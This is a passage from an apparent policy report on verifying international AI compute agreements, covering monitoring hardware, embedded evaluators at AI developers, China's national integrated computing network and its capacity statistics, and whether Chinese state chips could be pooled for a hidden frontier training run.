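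The cost of monitoring depends on how precise the verifier needs to be. Baker and colleagues estimate that a small margin of error could require a sensor or tap for every AI chip, and therefore millions of devices. One sensor per rack would be cheaper but less precise. Cankaya wants the whole system to cost less than 10% of the hardware it monitors, ideally less than 1%. Nobody has built a system large enough to test these targets.

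Estimates of how long it would take to equip existing data centres also differ. Cankaya aims for weeks or months, using parts already on the market. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* concluded in 2024 that the vast majority of its methods needed years of research first. Cankaya's target could still be realistic for installing a finished system, but the design is a working draft, and Cankaya asks experts to find its mistakes. Whistleblower programmes and interviews could start sooner.

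None of these checks covers chips at a site the owner has not declared. Cankaya and colleagues exclude the problem from their proposal, and *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) calls finding such sites a critical challenge. Baker and colleagues would check random samples of chips at every stage from manufacture to destruction. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* also describes tracking chips as more reliable than searching for secret buildings, because few companies make the chips. Both approaches are harder to apply to chips that companies have already sold.

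An owner could also move a run between declared sites, or use some chips at declared sites and others elsewhere, so that no single check finds much. Baker and colleagues suggest setting the limit for each check at perhaps half the overall limit. The verifier would also have to inspect all sites over the same period, because otherwise the owner could show it the same idle chips twice.

The gateways would make moving a run harder. A 12 TB checkpoint would take 28 days to leave through the 5 MB/s channel. To combine updates for a model with a trillion weights, compressed as much as Covenant-72B's were, each site would have to send about 22 MB/s, more than four times the channel's capacity. The real capacity would be smaller, because chips that are training do not produce replies in which to hide data. But an owner could send the checkpoint openly and describe it as something else, so the verifier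 would still have to examine large transfers.

### Prototypes and embedded evaluators

No complete system of this kind was operating in late 2026, and researchers had tested possible components only on one or two machines or in a simulated building. Cankaya and colleagues simulated their gateway in software at 39 megabits per second, while a typical link at the edge of a data centre carries 100 gigabits per second. Other researchers have built packet filters that work at that speed, and Cankaya's team expects that a few engineers would need several months to build a demonstration device.

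Secure computing inside chips is further along. The UK's AI Security Institute has used it in a pilot with Anthropic and the non-profit OpenMined to run confidential safety tests. Such a test can show how a particular model behaves, but not what the rest of the owner's chips are doing.

Embedded evaluators are the closest thing to permanent outside inspectors at an AI developer. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to let independent evaluators work inside the company, and OpenAI soon made a similar commitment. According to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, Anthropic said evaluators would be able to observe training, speak to staff and examine how the company builds and deploys models. The arrangements are voluntary, and the companies choose the evaluators.

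Anthropic went further in October. Reuters reported in *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* that six METR employees had received company computers, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk teams. Anthropic can require narrow redactions in METR's reports but cannot veto the findings, and METR can publicly object to redactions. Other evaluators have less access, and those in the lowest of three tiers need approval to publish.

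OpenAI was still finalising its contracts in October, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). It had also dismissed three employees, two of whom said they believed it was over how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputed this and said the three had broken its rules on sensitive information. Whichever account is right, staff who fear for their jobs are less likely to tell an evaluator about a hidden run.

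METR's access might let it learn of a large undeclared run from staff or internal documents, but Reuters does not mention access to records of how Anthropic uses all its chips. METR cannot see the model architecture, so it could not independently calculate a run's FLOP from the model's design. It also cannot see customer data, so it could not re-run a random sample of real requests.

Anthropic also rents nearly all its chips, so even full access to its records would cover only its share of the machines at Amazon, Google and SpaceX. Those companies use other chips in the same fleets for their own work, and Anthropic's agreement with METR does not let METR see that work.

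## China's national integrated computing network

China's government is trying to link data centres into a national integrated computing network (全国一体化算力网), so that a customer in one city can use chips in another. These data centres have many more owners than the chips Anthropic uses, which belong to a handful of companies. By late 2026, officials were monitoring more than half of the country's AI computing capacity, but customers could find only a small part of it on a shared national platform.

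### From hubs to a network

The programme began as a policy on where to build data centres. In May 2021, China's planning commission, the National Development and Reform Commission, and other agencies issued a plan for computing hubs, *全国一体化大数据中心协同创新体系算力枢纽实施方案*, to match supply to demand, save energy and prevent a disorderly rush to build. In early 2022, they approved eight hub regions with ten data-centre clusters.

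Four of the network's eight hubs are in or near the main centres of demand: Beijing–Tianjin–Hebei, the Yangtze River Delta, the Greater Bay Area around Guangzhou and Shenzhen, and Chengdu–Chongqing. The other four are in Inner Mongolia, Guizhou, Gansu and Ningxia. The programme is called "East Data, West Computing" (东数西算) because it sends work from the crowded east to the west. Tianyi Cloud (2022), China Telecom's cloud business, planned to use its Inner Mongolia and Guizhou sites for backups and offline analysis, and to keep video and online shopping close to eastern users.

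In December 2023, five government bodies, including the planning commission and the new National Data Administration, issued "implementation opinions" that added the idea of a network. They wanted the hubs to receive 60% of the country's new computing capacity by the end of 2025, according to Xinhua's *China accelerates building of national computing power network* (2023). In *深入实施“东数西算”工程 促进各类各区域算力资源一体化调运* (2024), an interview on a local government website, an official of the data administration said the network was meant to dispatch all kinds of computing resources across the country through linked regional, provincial and city platforms.

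The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology followed in May 2025 with an action plan for connecting computing centres, *算力互联互通行动计划*. The ministry wanted common standards, identifiers and rules by 2026, along with links to the public capacity of the country's leading computing companies. It wanted nearly all public capacity connected in a standard way by 2028. The ministry did not define "public", which seems to mean capacity that an owner offers to others. If so, the plan does not cover chips that a company keeps for its own research.

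The five-year plan for 2026 to 2030 made the network a national project. *China steps up efforts to build integrated nationwide computing power network* (Wang and Wu, 2026) reports that the plan also continues the East Data, West Computing programme and provides for several tiers of computing centres. In October 2026, the Communist Party's Central Committee and the State Council issued guidelines for the network. A national plan for information technology, summarised in Yicai's *国家信息化“十五五”规划* (2026), added closer coordination with electricity and communications.

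The network's central piece, a unified national platform for monitoring and scheduling computing resources, was still missing in November. Global Times' *China unveils 2030 roadmap for next-generation networks* lists it among the things three agencies plan to establish. Li Chao, a spokesperson for the planning commission, had acknowledged in June that the technology and procedures for monitoring and dispatch still needed a breakthrough (Liu Yuanyuan 2026, *全国一体化算力网加快建设*).

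### Who does what

The planning commission coordinates the network and decides where the hubs go, although Li said market forces would play the decisive role in building it. The data administration works with the commission on monitoring and dispatch. The industry ministry writes technical standards, issues identifiers for computing capacity and has its own platforms, so its systems overlap with those built by the commission and the data administration.

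| Platform | Government body behind it | What it holds | Reported reach in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring and dispatch platform | National Data Administration | AI capacity of connected centres | 1,450 EFLOPS and over 20 dispatch bodies, August |
| China Computing Power Platform | Industry ministry | Registered users, products for sale, monitoring data | 31 provinces, over 10,000 companies, over 2,000 products, September |
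| National Computing Internet Service Platform | Industry ministry | Identifiers for computing capacity | 11.98 million identifiers and 362 EFLOPS, end of September |

One EFLOPS is 10¹⁸ FLOP per second. The figures come, in order, from Yicai's *全国一体化算力网加快构建 20余家算力调度主体入驻* (2026), Zhou's *我国实现一体化算力统筹监测* (2026), and United Daily News's *陸算力產業高速增長 賦能人工智能發展* (2026). United Daily News puts the country's AI capacity at 2,592 EFLOPS at the end of September. The data administration's platform therefore covered at least 56% of that capacity, and the identifier platform had pooled at most 14%. The administration still called its system a "test and verification" platform when the dispatch bodies joined in August.

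Local governments run their own platforms and recruit suppliers. In 2026, Shanghai invited companies to become partners. Suppliers had to promise to connect to the city's platforms, report the type and amount of their capacity, and serve local users reliably (Shanghai's data bureau and communications administration, 2026). Chongqing's plan, *重庆市建设新型能源算力枢纽实施方案* (2026), sets a target of 100 EFLOPS of dispatchable capacity by 2027, some of it in Xinjiang. Under an earlier draft, Chongqing's platform was to link with one provincial platform outside the city in 2025, three by 2026 and five by 2027.

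The three state telecom carriers, China Telecom, China Mobile and China Unicom, supply the network's long-distance links. They also own data centres and sell cloud services, which makes them some of the network's largest suppliers. China Unicom expected to invest about 55 billion yuan in 2025 and to spend 28% more on computing than in 2024, according to Huanqiu's *互联互通推动算力随需获取*.

Private clouds join as suppliers. Shanghai's invitation was open to any company in good standing that could build and operate computing centres, usually for at least a year. Once connected, a company reports its capacity to the city, but the invitation covers what it sells through the platforms.

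### How a job should reach a distant centre

The industry ministry's 2025 plan describes the parts of a system that would let a customer find and use chips in another province. The parts work together in five steps.

1. **Registration.** The owner registers its capacity and receives an identifier, a code for the owner, industry, location, type of computing and specifications.
2. **Common interfaces.** The owner lets platforms query what is available and accepts jobs through the same commands and communication protocols as other centres.
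3. **Dispatch.** The customer searches a regional or industry platform, which matches the request with available capacity and finds a network path to it.
4. **Network link.** The customer's data travel to the centre over a carrier's lines. By the end of 2025, China had built 145 trunk cables around the hubs, and a signal from any province could reach them within 20 milliseconds, according to Liu Yuanyuan.
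5. **Payment.** The customer pays for "card-hours" (chip-hours) or "machine-hours". Local subsidies can cover part of the cost. Lian (2026) reports that Hohhot, the capital of Inner Mongolia, offers 50 million yuan a year in computing vouchers.

Each step adds to the platforms' records. Registration shows who owns the chips and where they are, and metering shows how much computing a customer used. The ministry also wants platforms to monitor whether centres run safely and perform well. Its plan does not require a record of what a job computes, so a platform would have about as much information as a cloud provider's billing department. Each centre's operator would still hold the chip readings and the records of traffic between machines.

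The national supercomputing internet connects centres with different kinds of chips. At its Zhengzhou node, tens of thousands of Chinese-made accelerators already process work from Beijing, Shanghai and Shenzhen. Huanqiu describes a small weather-forecasting company that uses the service and an antibody project that cut a month of calculations to a week. These jobs are far below frontier scale.

The ministry's plan includes large training jobs. The ministry aims for clusters of 10,000 and even 100,000 accelerators of different makes that can train one model with trillions of weights. This is a research goal, and mixing fast and slow chips is difficult in a synchronised run.

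### Why the capacity figures are hard to compare

China's official figures for AI computing capacity cannot be reliably converted into a number of H100s. Capacity was 1,590 EFLOPS at the end of 2025, according to CCPIT's *China ranks second globally in intelligent computing power* (2026), and 1,882 EFLOPS three months later. If these figures measured peak speed in 16-bit arithmetic, where 1,000 H100s provide one EFLOPS, the 2025 figure would equal about 1.6 million H100s. Epoch AI estimates that Chinese owners have about a million H100-equivalents, excluding smuggled chips.

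Some totals combine different kinds of computing. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology's *中国综合算力评价白皮书* (2023) counted 180 EFLOPS at the end of 2022 by adding general-purpose, AI and supercomputing capacity. These can be measured at different precisions. Shenzhen's targets for 2025, in *深圳市算力基础设施高质量发展行动计划*, were 14 EFLOPS of general-purpose capacity in 32-bit arithmetic, 25 of AI capacity in 16-bit and 2 of supercomputing capacity in 64-bit. An H100 is about 15 times slower in 64-bit than in 16-bit arithmetic, so it would take about 30,000 H100s to provide Shenzhen's 2 EFLOPS of supercomputing capacity but only 2,000 to provide 2 EFLOPS of AI capacity.

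The result also depends on what officials count. The academy's *先进计算暨算力发展指数蓝皮书* (2025) gives a 2023 total of 230 EFLOPS based on data centres and 435 EFLOPS based on servers shipped over six years.

The figures for AI capacity alone also contain a break. The *算力基础设施高质量发展行动计划* (2023), issued by six agencies in October 2023, set a target of over 300 EFLOPS of total computing capacity by 2025, with 35% for AI. China had 90 EFLOPS of AI capacity by the end of 2024, roughly on course for that target. But the planning commission said that the March 2026 figure of 1,882 EFLOPS was 2.5 times that of a year earlier, which implies about 750 EFLOPS in March 2025.

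1,882 ÷ 2.5 ≈ 753 EFLOPS, or more than eight times 90

Capacity cannot have grown eightfold in three months, so officials must have changed what they counted or how they measured it. A national census may be the reason. Shanghai's economy and information commission (2025) told carriers, data-centre companies and cloud companies to report their capacity as of midnight on 31 March 2025. They had to give the number of chips, the share made in China and the share of racks in use. The census covered centres that were running, under construction or planned, and it relied on companies to report accurately.

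The data administration states that its 1,450 EFLOPS are in 16-bit arithmetic, but the commission and United Daily News don't specify the number format for their totals. A centre that reported the 8-bit speed of its H100s would give a figure twice their 16-bit speed.

### Idle chips and the sale of spare hours

The network is meant partly to reduce waste. Xinhua's *“十五五”开局之年推进算力网建设观察* (2026) reports that regions had mostly built centres for themselves, leaving "islands" of capacity with different standards. Cao Zhiguang, a vice-president at a subsidiary of the computer maker Sugon, told Xinhua that sharing work among centres and moving it away from busy hours had raised use of the network's capacity from under 50% to full load. This is a company's account of its own service, and it gives no dates or method. The figures probably refer to the share of capacity with a job assigned, not to how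 close the chips come to peak speed.

Software is another source of waste. Shi Tianhui, co-founder of the Chinese company Qingcheng Jizhi, said many customers buy domestic chips and then struggle to run them efficiently, according to United Daily News's *陸官方力推算力網 市場訂單爆發、客戶買單意願高*. A network can send work to idle machines, but that doesn't by itself make their software faster.

The ministry's 2025 plan encourages carriers, cloud companies and data-centre operators to try selling computing by the card-hour to businesses and consumers, for uses from model training to cloud desktops. This could let them sell small, scattered blocks of unused time, but the plan does not estimate how much is available.

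There may be less spare computing capacity to sell than when the ministry wrote the plan, because demand has risen. Xinhua reports that China's daily token use passed 140 trillion in March 2026, over 1,000 times the level two years earlier. In October, builders at a site in Ningxia were preparing to work through the winter to meet orders, according to CCTV's *算力网加速织就 助力数字中国建设* (2026). Overbuilding is still a concern, and President Xi Jinping warned against disorderly expansion on a visit to Inner Mongolia that month.

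### Training across 2,000 kilometres

Selling spare hours works best for jobs that fit in one centre. Liu Yunjie, chief scientist at Purple Mountain Laboratories, a state-backed research institute in Nanjing, wants centres to work together on the same job. He proposed a "high-speed rail for computing power" in the Communist Party journal *Qiushi* in October 2026, arguing in part that better networks would help China use scattered chips while its access to advanced ones is limited.

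Ginger River's *China's Plan for a "High-Speed Rail" of Computing Power* reports that Liu cites tests in which training across sites 2,000 km apart reached 98% of the efficiency of a single-site cluster. Liu is a leading advocate of the technology, and Ginger River describes no independent check of the findings. The significance of the result depends on the size of the model, the number of chips, the speed of the link and how often the sites synchronised.

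In a run with 10-second steps, 98% efficiency would mean that each step took about 0.2 seconds longer. Distance is a small part of that, since light takes only about 0.01 seconds to travel 2,000 km through fibre. The amount of data matters more. If the chips sat idle while two sites exchanged gradients, the link would need these speeds to finish in time:

| Model | Gradient | Speed in each direction | Links of 400 Gbps |
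|---|---|---|---|
| 10 billion weights | 20 GB | 0.8 terabits per second | 2 |
| 671 billion weights (DeepSeek-R1) | 1.34 TB | 54 terabits per second | 134 |

Developers can cut the number of links DeepSeek-R1 needs to about three by having chips keep calculating while data travel. Synchronising less often can cut it further. A good result with a small model would therefore be weak evidence about a frontier run.

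China is increasing the capacity of its links. United Daily News reports more than 70 computing transmission channels between the hubs, and Hubei province has 400 Gbps routes from Wuhan to Yichang and to Shiyan. The November roadmap calls for adding 400 and 800 Gbps links between hubs and areas of high demand, with trials at 1.6 terabits per second. The industry ministry's 2025 plan also supports carrier-run trial networks. Customers would share these routes with other traffic, so a route's listed speed is an upper limit on what one training job could use.

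## Whether Chinese state compute could be pooled for a secret run

A government that can direct jobs to data centres in every province could, in principle, pool their chips for its own training run. There is no public evidence that China has done this, or that anyone has concealed a frontier run on its state-run chips.

The closest official allegation concerns a private company's hardware. In Reuters' *China's DeepSeek trained AI model on Nvidia's best chip despite US ban* (2026), a senior Trump administration official said DeepSeek had trained its latest model on Nvidia's Blackwell chips, possibly in breach of US export controls. The official believed that the chips were in Inner Mongolia and that DeepSeek would remove technical signs of their use. Even if the allegation is true, DeepSeek was hiding its chips, not its training run, since it was about to release the model.

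Other claims are scenarios. Webster, a senior fellow at the Atlantic Council, suggests in *Beijing Military City may be top cover for a covert AGI program* that a huge, heavily guarded military complex in south-west Beijing could hide a campus for developing artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people at most tasks. Webster acknowledges that a preliminary, non-specialist search found no public evidence of large-scale AI computing there. ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment* imagines three futures for a Chinese model as capable as Anthropic's Claude Mythos. In one, the model stays inside laboratories and ministries, and outsiders hear only rumours.

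Reports of China's "hidden computing power" reflect a difference in what is counted. The Russian news site VPK, relaying the South China Morning Post, reported that China's official total of 1,882 EFLOPS was over 6,000 times the Chinese capacity on the Top500 list. That list covers only a narrow class of supercomputers, while the official total includes cloud and AI data centres.

Analysts also disagree about whether Beijing would want such a project. The Jamestown Foundation's *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing’s AI Strategy* argues that the state treats AGI as a national goal and builds computing centres partly to reach it. RAND's *Full Stack* (2025) describes a government more interested in AI's economic and industrial uses. Qian, in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, argues that fears of a secret Chinese advantage often mistake ambition for capability, and that the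 real limit is the supply of advanced chips.

### The stock of chips

ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates China's compute at about 2.8 million H100-equivalents, with a 90% range of 1.8 to 4.8 million. This total includes legal imports, smuggled chips, domestic production and chips rented abroad. ChinaTalk reached nearly the same figure in a separate estimate based on what Chinese models need for training and use.

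About a million of the 2.8 million are in other countries, where foreign providers hold the billing records, so they would be a poor choice for a secret state run. The table covers most of the remaining 1.8 million and compares each group of chips with 100-day training runs.

| Chips in China | H100-equivalents | Share for 10²⁶ FLOP | Share for 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huawei Ascend 910C | 499,000 | 10–19% | 52–97% |
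| Huawei Ascend 910B | 202,000 | 26–48% | more than the stock |
| Other Chinese makes | 203,000 | no training figures | no training figures |
| Nvidia H20 | 224,000 | 15% | 74% |
| Nvidia H800 | 116,000 | 28% | more than the stock |
| Nvidia A100 and A800 | 101,000 | 33% | more than the stock |
| Smuggled, mostly Nvidia | 452,000 (194,000–1.3 million) | 3–17% | 12–85% |

The Nvidia shares use the earlier chip-count formula with 35% utilisation. The calculation for Huawei's chips follows Cunningham's *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* (2026), which assumes that a run makes progress only 40% to 75% of the time and reaches 30% utilisation while it does. The 30% comes from *Pangu Ultra MoE* (2025), in which Huawei reports training a large model on about 6,000 Ascend chips. The 40% to 75% range is Cunningham's own estimate.

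A run of 10²⁶ FLOP would therefore need 67,000 to 126,000 Ascend 910Cs for 100 days. A run the size of Grok 4's would need 335,000 to 628,000, or more than half of all the 910Cs China had acquired. Many companies own those chips, and most presumably bought them because they needed them.

Smuggled chips are the largest group outside ordinary sales records. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) gives a median estimate of 660,000 H100-equivalents through 2025, higher than ChinaTalk's, and describes both figures as highly uncertain. Customs data also suggest a large trade. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of corresponding exports.

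One smuggling operation could have supplied a large run. US prosecutors accuse Supermicro employees of diverting $2.5 billion of servers, which Epoch converts to about 141,000 H100-equivalents. Prosecutors explicitly allege delivery to China for only $510 million of the servers. If the mix of chips was the same, that is about 29,000 H100-equivalents, slightly fewer than a run of 10²⁶ FLOP needs. But there is no sign that a single buyer received them all, and much of the trade that journalists have documented consists of orders for a few hundred to a few thousand chips.

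Chinese officials may know more about these chips than foreign governments do. Epoch notes that selling them is legal within China, so their owners have less reason to hide them at home. Still, a company might leave them out of its official filings to avoid American attention.

### What Chinese chips have trained

The largest documented runs on Chinese chips are well below 10²⁶ FLOP. Meituan, a delivery company, says it trained its LongCat-2.0 model on more than 50,000 domestic accelerators. Cunningham estimates that the run used about 10²⁵ FLOP and would have lasted about 33 days if the chips were similar to the Ascend 910B. The account is technically plausible, but Meituan has not disclosed the run's duration, utilisation or failure rate, and outsiders cannot verify that it finished without serious setbacks.

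Huawei trained *Pangu Ultra* (2025), a model with 135 billion weights, on 13.2 trillion tokens using 8,192 Ascend chips. By the formula used earlier for low-communication runs, this took about 1.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which is about a tenth of the former US reporting threshold and a fiftieth of the estimate for Grok 4.

A strong model may not need 10²⁶ FLOP, though. Some Western commentators rank Moonshot's Kimi K3 among frontier models, and Cunningham estimates that its main training stage took about 2.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Moonshot has not published how much training data it used, so Cunningham assumes it used as much as Meituan. K3 uses only a small part of its 2.8 trillion weights for each token, which keeps the computation low. Cunningham estimates that 27,000 of Huawei's newer Ascend 950DT chips could do such a run in 90 days.

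A secret project would also need chips for the research before the final run. Cunningham expects this research to require priority access to a large cluster for many months. DeepSeek and Moonshot still appear to keep Nvidia chips for their most important training.

### Mixed chips and sites built for inference

A planner can't simply add up the rows of the table. Suppose a synchronised run splits work equally between an H100 and an Ascend 910B, which is about a third as fast. The H100 sits idle for about two-thirds of each step, so the pair delivers about 0.67 of its 1.34 H100-equivalents, wasting half its computing power.

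A developer could avoid most of this loss by giving each chip work in proportion to its speed. The harder problem is that chips from different makers use different software, communication systems and number formats. Cunningham found little public evidence that anyone has trained a single model across several makers' chips. Platforms such as SenseTime's SenseCore can assign separate jobs to different types of chip, but that is much easier than using them together in one run.

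Pluralis-8B, which volunteers trained mostly on consumer GPUs, is probably the closest public test of mixed hardware. But its training run was nearly 4,000 times smaller than one of 10²⁶ FLOP, and it is not evidence that Huawei and Nvidia chips can work together.

Getting even one type of Chinese chip to run large models can take a lot of engineering. *On the Limitations of Non-GPU AI Accelerators for Large-Model Inference* (2026) describes running two large models on 16 Ascend 910 cards. The engineers had to patch the software twelve times, turn off several performance features to get correct results, and build tools to handle recurring device faults. They were outside users running inference, and Huawei's own engineers would have less trouble. A local computing centre that had to join a secret training run would probably need Huawei's help.

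Many Chinese chips are also in the wrong place or of the wrong kind for training. The H20, which Nvidia designed for the Chinese market, has fast memory but only about 15% of an H100's arithmetic speed. Matching the 165,000 H100s in the Grok 4-sized example would take about 1.1 million H20s. TechNode (2026), citing Bloomberg, reports that DeepSeek plans to install at least 160,000 Ascend 950DTs in Inner Mongolia for inference and has no current plans to train on them. In theory, that many chips could finish 10²⁶ FLOP in roughly 70 to 120 days, but only if DeepSeek installed a network fast enough for training.

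Inference sites would be more useful for supporting work, such as generating synthetic data and the attempts that reinforcement learning needs, while the best cluster did the synchronised training. Cunningham suggests that China's other chips could also run experiments and tests. This kind of pooling does not need shared software or fast links between sites.

### Many small centres or one large cluster

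The state could split a run across many small centres, using the national network and low-communication training to join them. Ten to nineteen centres with 6,500 Ascend 910Cs each could complete 10²⁶ FLOP in 100 days, before any loss from infrequent synchronisation. A run the size of Grok 4's would need 52 to 97 such centres.

A great advantage of pooling is that the centres already exist. Rahman considers financial and procurement intelligence well suited to finding a distributed run, but a government that used existing centres would not have to buy anything. Each site would also be hard to pick out. By Cunningham's figures, 6,500 Ascend 910Cs use about 9 megawatts, and *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* cites an estimate of about 500 data centres worldwide with more than 10 megawatts. Rahman points out that finding one site would be enough to give an inspector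 evidence of the others, but foreign inspectors currently have no right to enter.

China may also have plenty of unused capacity. ChinaTalk's second estimate assumes that only 10% to 30% of the country's installed chips are running at a given moment, which would leave well over a million H100-equivalents idle. But the assumption is contested, and demand has since risen.

Nobody has shown this route working at anything near the necessary scale. The largest public low-communication run was about 200 times too small, and the tests over 2,000 km that Liu Yunjie cites may have used small models. A secret project would have to be the first to solve both the training problem and the mixed-chip problem.

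The evidence favours a single large cluster that a company runs under state direction. Meituan and Huawei have both described large runs on one type of domestic chip, and Huawei is building bigger units for such runs. Its Atlas 950 SuperPoD can link up to 8,192 chips, according to Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (2026). A state laboratory or telecom carrier could host the cluster instead, but there appears to be no public evidence that a state-owned centre has the 67,000 or more matching chips needed for a 10²⁶ FLOP run.

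Huawei's site at Horinger is the best-documented candidate. At the rates Cunningham assumes for Ascend chips, the whole site would need about two to four months for 10²⁶ FLOP, and 10 to 20 months for a run the size of Grok 4's. Both estimates require its buildings to work together despite their mix of 910B and 910C chips. A run the size of Kimi K3's would take two to four weeks, and far fewer people would have reason to ask about it.

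A site like Horinger cannot be kept secret. Epoch AI worked out when individual buildings began operating by looking for spinning cooling fans, water vapour and parked cars in satellite images. It also used a local government announcement that one building had passed its completion checks. But none of this reveals what the chips are computing, so the government could hide a run at a known site, although foreign intelligence services might still learn of it from people who worked there.

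Building a hidden site would be harder. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) traces 15.7 million of the 20.2 million chips produced worldwide to their owners. It estimates that further tracing would leave about a million unaccounted for, and uses this as a rough upper limit on the largest hidden cluster anywhere. A secret site of 10,000 or even 100,000 H100-equivalents cannot be completely ruled out, but according to the paper, a site of 100,000 would be difficult to conceal.

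### Who inside China would know

The two routes would expose a run to different people.

| Group | Many small centres | One large cluster |
|---|---|---|
| Dispatch-platform staff | Capacity disappears in several provinces at once | One site's capacity falls, if the site is on the platform |
| Carrier engineers | Regular traffic among the same centres for months | Little traffic leaves the site |
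| Local officials | Several governments hear from centres that cannot serve local firms | One government handles power and building permits |
| Chip suppliers | Engineers from several makers help to adapt the software | One maker's engineers work at the site |
| Displaced users | Many small customers in different places | Colleagues and a few large customers |

Most of these people would know only that someone had taken a large amount of capacity. Officials could explain this as government work, and few staff would probably ask more. The chip supplier's engineers would learn the most, because they would have to fix faults in the training software. If Huawei ran the project on its own chips, the supplier, the operator and the training team would all be inside one company.

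The training team might also be small. According to Qian, DeepSeek had about a twentieth of Anthropic's headcount at the end of 2025, so a Chinese project could have fewer potential whistleblowers than an American one, where hundreds of people may be named as contributors to a model. But China has few engineers who have trained models on tens of thousands of chips, and their colleagues would notice if they left for a project they could not discuss.

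The national network's records of ownership and location make secrecy from officials harder, but they would also help a central planner choose which centres to requisition. The records matter mainly for a run spread across many centres, which is less likely to work than one on a single large cluster. The government can take over a large cluster without a dispatch platform, by giving an order to the company that owns it. The platform might not record the change, since it covers only part of the country's AI capacity.

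Requisitioning enough chips for a run the size of Grok 4's would probably also affect people outside China. It would take more than half of the country's 910Cs, or most of its H20s, away from companies that use them to serve customers. Cunningham notes that OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many AI models, sends about 1.1 trillion tokens a day to DeepSeek's models alone. If several Chinese developers slowed down or raised prices at the same time, foreign customers would notice, but they could not tell a secret training run from an ordinary chip shortage.
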